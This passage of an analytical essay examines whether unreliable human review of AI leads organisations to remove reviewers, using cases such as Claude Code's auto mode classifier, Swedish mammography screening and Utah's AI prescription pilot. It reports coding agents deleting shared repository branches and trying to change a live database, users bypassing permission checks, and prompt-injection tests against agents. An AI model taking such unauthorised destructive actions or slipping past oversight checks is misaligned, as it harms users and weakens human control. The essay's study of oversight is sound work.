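Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness, so it required warnings about the program's flaws and relied on the judge's discretion. Green objects that if the court would not trust the program without a judge to correct its errors, it needed evidence that judges could correct them. In his view, officials who distrust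 an algorithm should improve it, and stop using it if they cannot.

He does not want governments to let algorithms decide without human oversight, or to ban algorithms altogether. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval.

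The obvious reply is that restricting AI also does harm when the AI is better than the people it would help or replace. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support helped radiologists find about 14 more cancers in every 10,000 women screened. A health service that waited for proof that its radiologists could catch the AI's misses would have found those cancers later. Not all of them would have been fatal, but some of the delays would probably have led to deaths. If the gap on emergency cases in Microsoft's study held up with real patients, waiting would do much more harm.

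Green's proposal can accommodate some of this. A trial like MASAI produces the kind of evidence he asks agencies for, and it would count in favour of using the AI. His approach has drawbacks before such evidence exists, and for services that are slow to win approval. The reply shows that hospitals should not keep out a useful AI, but the radiologists in MASAI stayed in place, so it provides little evidence about whether hospitals should remove them.

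Whether poor review should lead to less AI or fewer reviewers depends mostly on how well people would do without the AI. Take the organisation whose AI makes 500 errors and whose reviewers catch only 60, leaving 440. If its staff working alone would make 300 errors, it should stop using the AI until it improves. If they would make 1,000, returning to staff working alone would be a serious mistake. The organisation could then reasonably ask whether catching 60 errors is worth the expense, since the AI alone would be only slightly worse than the AI with reviewers.

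Green's position is most persuasive for decisions like sentencing, where people disagree about what a good decision is and object to some uses of an algorithm however accurate it is. It's less persuasive for finding tumours, where almost everyone agrees on the aim and later tests can show which judgment was right.

### When an organisation can do without reviewers

Removing human reviewers is easiest to defend when something else already does their job better. One example is checking mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small core program, the kernel, tests every step against fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. If the kernel accepts a million-line proof, a mathematician who reads it all looking for a faulty step will add almost nothing.

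People still need to check what the AI has proved. Someone might ask for a theorem about every whole number above 5 and mistakenly get one about every whole number both above and below 5. Lean's kernel would accept the proof because no such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true. Someone also has to confirm that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions. Lean can list these, and the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so the reviewer is left with work that a person can do well.

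Few other kinds of work can be checked so completely. Software tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. A second AI may share the first one's mistakes or agree with whatever answer it is shown. In a sample from Everett's trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. An AI that checks another's work should therefore reach its own answer before it sees the other's, and the organisation should test whether the two fail on the same cases.

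Even without an independent check, removing the reviewer can be reasonable if mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A clinic may let an AI send appointment reminders that no one reviews first, since a patient who gets the wrong time can call to correct it. Removal can also be reasonable when failures unfold within seconds, as in Bainbridge's example, because a person who cannot react in time offers no protection.

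For more serious decisions, the organisation should compare the AI alone with the AI plus the best review it is willing to pay for. It should assign cases at random, have experts judge the results without knowing which group they came from, and weigh errors by the harm they do. If the AI alone makes errors in 2% of cases and good review halves that rate, about 2,300 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisation would learn almost nothing from a test of that size about an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Where such an error could kill someone, a hospital needs to plant errors or run a much longer trial before it can conclude that it doesn't need its reviewers.

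## Have institutions removed reviewers for this reason?

Whatever the merits of the argument for removal, the claimed loop requires organisations to act on it.

Public documents let us check this for five decisions. Google abandoned a car that its driver had to supervise. Anthropic stopped asking most users to approve each command its coding agent runs. A Swedish trial stopped having a second radiologist read most mammograms. Utah plans to stop having doctors check an AI that renews prescriptions, in stages. The European aviation regulator declined to support flying airliners with one pilot at the controls, even for part of a flight.

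None of the five cases shows the whole loop, though Google and Anthropic cited human inattention. Sweden and Utah had a shortage of doctors, and the Swedish trial also got better results with AI.

### Google's inattentive drivers

In autumn 2012 Google asked employees from outside its self-driving team to try the software on their commute. They drove a Lexus onto the freeway, settled into a lane and switched the software on. Google told them to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew a camera was filming them.

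It did not work, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), which Google's project published before it became a separate company. Over the following weeks people failed to watch the road as they had promised. One turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop. Another fell asleep. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later said the company dropped the idea of handing control back to drivers a couple of days after the nap, as Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* reports. (That report dates the filmed tests to 2013, so they may have run on into the new year.)

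Google's engineers considered other remedies, such as features that would keep drivers engaged enough to take over. They also had research on how slowly drivers take over. In an American government study published in August 2015, some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and regain control. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers almost 500 metres in that time. Google had made its decision about two years before the study came out, so the study can't have prompted it.

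Waymo said its own tests led it to build cars that need no human intervention. It added that such cars would also help people who cannot drive, and a car could hardly rely on those passengers to take over.

This is a clear case of an organisation citing poor human supervision as a reason to do without it, but it has little to do with deskilling. The employees still drove themselves to the freeway on every commute, and their attention lapsed within weeks. They stopped watching because the software worked, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulator relied on their monitoring aid.

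Google's decision also differs from the claimed loop, in which the reviewers leave and the AI stays the same, so more of its errors get through. Google dropped the feature that needed a supervisor and set out to build a car good enough to drive alone, rather than removing reviewers from a system already in service. Green gives governments similar advice: if people cannot oversee a system, improve it or do not use it.

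The account comes from a company explaining why it was not selling the semi-autonomous features that other carmakers had begun to offer, so it had an interest in making those features look unsafe. Still, the company was unusually direct about its motive and has stuck to that explanation, later arguing publicly against handoffs between automated driving systems and people.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

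Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command on their computer or changed a file. Anthropic had reason to want this check, because an agent at the company once deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change a live database.

People who see many requests for approval stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic had introduced auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a separate AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise.

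In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers. By then the approval rate was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which said such a high rate suggested many users were approving "reflexively".

An approval rate can't establish that by itself, because most of the requests were probably harmless, as the company acknowledged. So it ran a test with planted errors. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

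| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than auto mode alone. For reviewers who behave like these testers, then, the human check adds almost nothing to the automated one.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like approval fatigue developing within hours. Some of the drop may come from who was still being tested, since people who approve everything reach the fiftieth request sooner.

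People may do better at their real work than the 13.6% suggests. The testers were not working on their own code, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognise the danger or barely read the requests.

The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode. Someone working on a live database might keep manual approval because the work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

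### How good was the replacement?

At launch, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted inside the company. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the classifier would treat the request as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. An attentive user would be well placed to catch that mistake, because they know what they meant.

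Part of the case for auto mode is that the agent itself needs less supervision. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents had to read. None of its attacks succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. With every permission check switched off, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the latest Claude models, so nearly all the protection against this threat came from the models' own resistance.

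Auto mode also saves time. Business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. So Anthropic had all three kinds of reason, because reviewers were failing, the AI did better and review took time.

### What else Anthropic could have tried

The company considered in some detail the alternative of running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do little damage. It judged this option safe but laborious, because users must configure every new capability and any task that needs the internet breaks the isolation.

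Neither of its two main posts reports an attempt to make people better at reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues start from the same fatigue, but they want developers to slow users down at a few strategic points and help them catch up on what the agent has been doing.

Judging by the company's own figures, asking users for fewer, larger decisions might have recovered some of the lost attention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but they show that the same users do read and object when a request seems worth reading. Reviewing plans would not replace a check on each command, since an agent can do something harmful that was not in its plan.

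Auto mode restored a check for the many users who had already removed themselves as reviewers. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it wrote that the feature was meant for users who did not review actions carefully, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the trouble. It called the feature "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully. Less than five months later, auto mode became the default for careful and careless users alike. This is the most ratchet-like part of the story, because the average user's carelessness became a reason to stop asking careful users for approval.

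The step is easy to undo, however. A user can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and anyone who had already set a different default kept it. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before important changes to live systems. It has not reversed the decision, and in October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

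People also remain the last resort, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the agent may have been working alone for hours, and the user has to judge a run of risky actions without having followed what led to them. Bainbridge's plant operators faced the same difficulty. Nobody has tested how well users make these judgments, or whether people who rely on auto mode for a year become worse at reviewing commands.

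### Programmers still check finished code

Auto mode removed a check on what the agent does while it works. Programmers can still review the agent's code before it goes into use, and the design of auto mode relies on this. The agent may edit files within a project without a check by the classifier, because people can inspect and undo those edits later through version control.

Customers described in the August announcement work this way. At Adobe, an agent updates pricing pages in auto mode and hands finished changes to engineers for review. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents work overnight and leave changes for people to review in the morning.

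Moving review to the end could overload reviewers. If an organisation produces 25% more changes and its reviewers spend the same total time on them, each change gets 20% less time on average. Reviewers might then miss more problems without having lost any skill.

Some programmers decide how closely to supervise AI according to who would suffer from a mistake. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews another team's code on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review himself. He is one person in a company's promotional material, so his example doesn't show how common this is. His reasoning is sensible, though, because he can fix his own project more easily than he can regain a colleague's trust.

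### Breast screening with fewer second readers

In the MASAI trial, a commercial AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and the usual two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports. If workload means the number of readings, a little arithmetic shows how many women still had two human readers. Let q be their share. The average number of readings per woman is then 1 + q, compared with 2 under the old system, so

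(1 + q) / 2 = 0.56,

which gives q = 0.12. About seven women in eight therefore had one human reader where they would otherwise have had two.

The remaining radiologists and the AI did better together than two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more cancers surfacing between screening rounds with AI. They estimated 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI group passed, but the upper end of the interval was close to the limit.

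Nobody removed the second reader on the grounds that AI had made second readers worse. The radiologists in the comparison group read without AI, and the case for change from the trial was that the new arrangement found more cancers with less work. Lund University, where much of the research took place, also describes breast radiologists as in short supply, and the researchers said that shortages strengthened the case for adoption. A presentation by the Swedish patient organisation HRF (2025) lists at least six regions planning to introduce AI-supported screening.

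Despite a shortage of human readers, the authorities did not drop them altogether. Region Skåne (2024), which runs health care in the far south of Sweden, judged that AI plus one radiologist was as good as two radiologists at finding suspected cancer, or better. In a companion assessment, Region Skåne (2024) considered using AI as the only reader. It noted that this could free up radiologists but rated the benefit to patients as "no difference or worse". The region accepted the evidence only for replacing one of the two radiologists.

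Sweden could still find it hard to return to double reading for every woman. That would take almost 80% more reading time than the AI-supported system uses, and breast radiologists take many years to train. If regions responded to the lighter workload by training fewer of them, the fifth link of the loop would be in place even though reviewers' failings had played no part in the decision. There is no sign yet that regions have.

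### Utah's plan to withdraw doctors in stages

Utah decided in advance how it would reduce human review. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI that renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to do this, but a Utah programme can waive such rules for a limited test. The patient confirms their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI then checks a pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and decides whether to renew. It cannot start a new treatment or handle controlled drugs.

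The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft but was signed by the parties in October 2025. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review each decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, while another AI reviews every conversation.

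The stated reason is a shortage of doctors. All but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and prescription renewals take up a good deal of doctors' time. Utah had already given nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others more power to prescribe, but the company argued that this had not solved the problem. It also pointed out that doctors often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. This last point is a complaint about weak human review, but AI had not caused the weakness.

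In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Officials declined. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they defended the pilot by pointing out that a physician still reviewed every renewal, even though the pilot is designed to phase out that review. They added that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each reduction in review, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot.

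The early results show how hard it is to interpret agreement between a reviewer and an AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information in the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one doctor was satisfied with 97% of all the recommended renewals.

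The rise from 91% to 97% means the second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes. But the second doctor saw only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the procedure could only raise the agreement rate. A fair test would also send some of the approved cases to a second doctor, who might object to a few of them.

According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many bad renewals the doctors would catch. The first reviewers also work for Doctronic, and the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

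When the AI refused to renew, doctors thought it overcautious 31% of the time. The company said it could adjust the system to approve more. If the company does so after the doctors have stepped back from reviewing, their earlier agreement will have been with a more cautious AI than the one in use.

The early stages are also too small to rule out rare harm. A type of mistake that never occurred in the first 250 patients could still affect about 1.2% of similar patients. Monthly sampling is a weak way to find such mistakes later. If ten patients a month received a wrong renewal, a 5% sample would miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample in about 35%. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human doctor at any point, which should catch some of the mistakes that sampling misses.

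About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Utah had planned to remove its reviewers but had not yet done so in July 2026, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals.

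If the pilot goes badly, returning to human review should be fairly easy. Doctors elsewhere in the state still renew prescriptions every day, so the skill will not disappear because of one small programme. But the shortage that motivated the pilot would remain, and patients who had come to depend on quick renewals would have to wait again.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

Pilots are the most obvious test of the claimed loop, because they have worked with automation for decades and there is evidence that some of their skills have suffered. Manufacturers and regulators have considered flying with fewer pilots, but large airliners still carry two.

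The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two proposals. One would let a pilot rest during cruise while the other flies alone, and the more ambitious one would have only one pilot for the entire flight. EASA wanted either arrangement to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots is today.

In June 2025, after a project that began in 2021, EASA concluded that even the modest proposal could not meet that standard in current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The pilot at the controls might collapse or fall asleep with nobody there to notice, and a resting pilot woken in an emergency might be groggy. Nobody would cross-check the flying pilot's actions, and that pilot could not easily go to the toilet.

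Nearly all of these are human weaknesses, and the agency treated them as reasons to keep a second human, which is the reverse of the claimed loop. Two people rarely fail in the same way at the same moment, and the agency doubted that existing technology could take over the second pilot's role.

The agency has postponed the idea, not permanently rejected it. It plans to develop cockpits that monitor pilots' alertness and lighten their workload, and to test them on flights with two pilots. If the technology works, the question of smaller crews will come up again. Technical progress and the industry's wish for efficiency prompted the original interest in smaller crews, so a future cut would not necessarily be related to pilots losing skill.

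### A standard that falls with the reviewers

EASA and Anthropic both asked essentially whether the new arrangement was at least as safe as current human practice. The aviation proposal failed this test, and Anthropic's auto mode passed.

Requiring a replacement to do as well as the human reviewers gives less protection against a gradual loss of oversight if the reviewers themselves get worse. A hypothetical automated check that caught only 10% of dangerous commands would have done worse than Anthropic's testers early in a session, when they caught about 17%, but better than them after 50 requests, when they caught about 5%. An organisation that measured its reviewers when they were tired could therefore replace them with something worse than the same reviewers when fresh. This problem did not decide Anthropic's case, because auto mode caught 89% and would have beaten the testers at either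 point.

This problem affects the Swedish trial less because its comparison group read mammograms without AI. Comparison groups like this will become harder to find as AI spreads.

### How much of the loop each case shows

| Case | Did review get worse after automation? | Was that a stated reason? | Did anyone consider other remedies? | Has it been reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cars | Yes, attention lapsed within weeks | Yes, along with access for non-drivers | Yes, features to keep drivers engaged | No |
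| Claude Code | Probably, within a session | Yes, along with speed and a better automated check | Yes, a sandbox | No, but users can opt out |
| Swedish screening | No evidence that it did | No, the reasons were better detection and scarce staff | The trial tested a partial cut, and Region Skåne also assessed a full one | No |
| Utah prescriptions | Not measured | No, the reason was scarce doctors | Yes, wider powers to prescribe | Cut still to come in July 2026 |
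| Airline pilots | Some skills appear to have suffered | No cut took place | The regulator chose to develop better cockpits | Nothing to reverse |

The Google and Anthropic cases reach the fourth link, where poor review becomes a reason to cut review. The evidence in both cases is about whether people paid attention, and neither company tested whether they had lost any skill. No case reaches the fifth link, where an organisation wants its reviewers back but cannot find or train them.

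These documents also contain no example of an organisation that removed its reviewers, regretted it and restored them. The closest example is still the accounting company that replaced its software, but it had never dismissed its accountants.

Five cases can't show that the full loop is rare. Companies seldom publish their reasons for cutting staff, and a manager who thought the reviewers had become useless might prefer to announce an improvement in the AI. The decisions other than Google's are also recent, and an organisation that stopped training reviewers in 2026 might not discover the loss of skill until its experienced people retired. Google's decision is old enough for its consequences to have appeared, but the drivers it concerned went on driving and so kept practising the skill.

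## What keeps reviewers able to catch errors, and do any rules require it?

Anthropic responded to inattentive reviewers by no longer consulting most of them. An organisation that wants to keep its reviewers can try to improve them by having them decide before they see the AI's answer, planting errors for them to find, scheduling work without AI, rotating staff or training people on simulated cases. Some of these remedies mainly help people pay attention and others mainly preserve skill, so the right choice depends on why reviewers are missing errors.

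### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an opinion of their own. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. In the simplest version, people record their own answer first.

Zana Buçinca's team tested three such features in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some workers saw the suggestion at once. Others, depending on their group, had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds.

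| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% |

When the AI suggested the wrong meal changes, the three forcing features undid a little under half of the harm, and people still did much worse than those without AI. The features did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds.

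Forcing may also have led people to reject some good advice. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that errs in 2% of cases, forcing would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion did at least about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a missed tumour, but not of a typing error.

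### What happened when professionals decided first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Half of the original group were assigned to see the AI's judgements from the start, and the rest to see them only after recording their own.

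The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely changed their minds and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so relying on it less lost them some accuracy. But those who saw the AI's answers from the start gained only a little accuracy, because they also followed its mistakes. They deferred very little on findings that could threaten the animal's life.

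Deciding first took no extra time in this study, but everyone had to record a judgement on all 33 findings, so the AI could save little time. At the imaginary hospital, where radiologists otherwise only check and sign a draft, reading every scan first would use up much of the time the AI saves.

Pathologists behaved differently in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated a percentage from images of tissue, saw the AI's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far they moved:

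weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

A value of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 means they adopted it. The average was 0.51, so a pathologist who first estimated 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 70% would typically end up near 50%. Pathologists moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their own better or worse, and moved further under time pressure.

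If a pathologist and an AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the average of their estimates is better than either, so it is reasonable for the pathologist to move partway toward the AI's estimate. Doing so becomes harmful when the AI is badly wrong and the pathologist had the evidence to see it. These pathologists may have moved so much more than the veterinary radiologists because they were estimating percentages, which can be averaged, while the radiologists had to choose between "present" and "absent".

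In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, letting the AI go first had some advantage. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who went first. They also took about a minute less per case, though that difference could be due to chance. When doctors went first, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

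That trial measured how well doctors diagnosed with help from a good AI, but a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors. An independent answer can help with that in other ways. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it leaves a record for later audits. It also gives the reviewer practice. A hospital could have its radiologists read a random tenth of scans before seeing the AI's draft. This would exercise their skill and show how well they work alone, while adding only a tenth of the time needed to do the same for every scan.

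### Prompts that make people think

Other forcing functions have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the recommendations, most clearly among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each task, and in three tasks the plan and draft contained a planted error. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

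People prompted to look for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those prompted to consider changes. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that either prompt helps. A further analysis in the same paper, adjusted for the tasks and people's traits, links the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback.

Showing people all of an AI's reasoning seems to help them catch errors more than hiding part of it and having them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions than no explanation did, but full explanations worked better still.

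These were tasks in which a person can check a full answer quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This could be part of the reason explanations have had mixed results in medicine. A radiologist can't easily confirm that a scan contains no tumour without searching the whole scan, however clear the AI's explanation is.

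### Users may prefer the less effective tool

In Buçinca's experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed the suggestion at once. The more people liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues found that people considered the prompt about changes more helpful, although those who used it accepted flawed work most often.

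Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* offers an explanation for this dislike. It describes how Louise David's team at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A hospital that chose software by asking radiologists which version they enjoyed would therefore risk choosing the one that helped them least as reviewers. However, Buçinca's participants were only slightly less keen to use the forcing designs regularly (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), and the difference could be due to chance.

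### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Their security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons that almost never appear. A system called threat image projection adds pictures of bombs, guns and knives to the images of some real bags. According to Hofer and Schwaninger, an officer who doesn't spot one within a set time gets a message saying it was there. Officers also get a message when they spot a planted threat, or when they raise an alarm on an image without one.

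Regulators in many countries require threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Britain's aviation security programme includes it for cabin baggage. The idea is older than airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar screens or inspected factory goods.

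Planted threats give officers feedback that real work almost never provides. They also counteract the prevalence effect by making targets less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that nothing was there.

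A hospital could use the same method. If one in 100 of its AI's drafts is wrong, adding 42 wrong drafts to every 1,000 would make about one in 20 wrong. To make the fewest mistakes, a radiologist should then reject a draft when their impression of it is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one, instead of at least 99 times. The extra drafts would give radiologists about 4% more to review. They would also lead to more false alarms, because people who expect more errors also reject more correct work.

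Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that planted threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. An officer might learn to recognise the flaws in a pasted image without getting better at finding real knives. A hospital could reduce this risk by planting errors that its AI had really made. It would also need a reliable way to withdraw every planted error before it reached a patient.

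Airports can measure only how well officers find fake bombs planted as tests. They cannot easily prove that the system makes officers better at finding real bombs, because there are almost none to find.

### Reviewing the reviewers

Seeded errors show how many mistakes reviewers catch, which the override rate cannot. They are less reliable for judging an individual reviewer. A radiologist who catches 80% of such errors in the long run could score from 60% to 95% on a set of 20 by chance. With 200 errors, the range narrows to about 74% to 86%. Hofer and Schwaninger studied when airports could use these results to assess individual officers, and they recommend pooling data.

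Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for reviewers who spend less and less time on each case but keep approving at the same rate. But they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to evaluate performance. Airports already use planted threats to identify officers who miss too many of them.

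People who know their score matters will also try to improve it, perhaps by looking only for the kinds of error the hospital plants. The results could also reinforce the claimed loop, because a manager who learns that radiologists miss half of the planted errors has a reason to train them, but also has better evidence for removing them than any override rate could provide. A hospital that wants honest effort from its radiologists would do well to decide beforehand what a poor result will lead to, and to tell them.

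### Regular work without AI

Planting errors tests whether reviewers use their skill, but they presumably have to practise to keep it. Several authors recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The World Economic Forum article compares this to pilots flying without the autopilot and recommends that employers require it rather than rely on each worker's good intentions. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

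The evidence that regular practice without AI keeps reviewers able to catch errors is indirect. Pilots with more recent practice fly better by hand, and the Japanese endoscopists who alternated between rooms with and without AI did not get worse at working alone. Neither finding shows how much practice is enough, so anyone who sets a quota has to guess.

Switching the AI off can also harm the people the work is meant to help. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support helped find about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women. If the clinics had screened one woman in ten without it, they would have found one or two fewer cancers per 10,000. They could avoid this by having radiologists read some scans alone before seeing the AI's result. Patients would still benefit from the AI, and radiologists would learn at once where they disagreed with it, though this would take extra time.

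### Breaks and rotation

Tired reviewers need rest more than practice. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of airport checkpoint officers based on data from planted threats. When the workload was high, the officers began to find fewer threats after ten minutes. The decline was only about 2% at first but then accelerated. Research on other attention tasks finds that breaks make people faster and more accurate.

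Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long-running work, and rotation between tasks. Rotation can also preserve skill if a reviewer moves to the same kind of work without AI. For example, a radiologist who moves from checking drafts to answering emails rests but doesn't practice reading scans.

Both remedies require more staff or slower work, and handovers also take time. A reviewer who takes over the supervision of an AI agent halfway through a long task does not know what it has done so far. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early for this reason. If reviewers changed every half-hour and each needed 15 minutes to catch up, the organisation would pay for 50% more reviewer time, so frequent rotation suits short, separate cases better than long ones.

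### Simulated cases

Simulation lets people safely practise on cases they rarely see in ordinary work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which medical simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Schwaninger and Wales studied training software that gives baggage screeners harder tasks as they improve, and reported that the screeners performed better a year later.

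Reviewers could practise on a library of old scans with known diagnoses. They would get immediate feedback, and the hospital could include many rare diseases. The main drawbacks are the time reviewers would spend away from patients and the work of building and updating the library.

People may get better at the exercises without getting better at the job. For example, practice with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the pilots in Casner's study with the faults they faced. Gan and Gan advise testing, for each task, whether exercises reproduce the range of cases that people meet in routine work. They also warn that counting hours on a course does not establish that anyone has learned.

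### Rules that require practice

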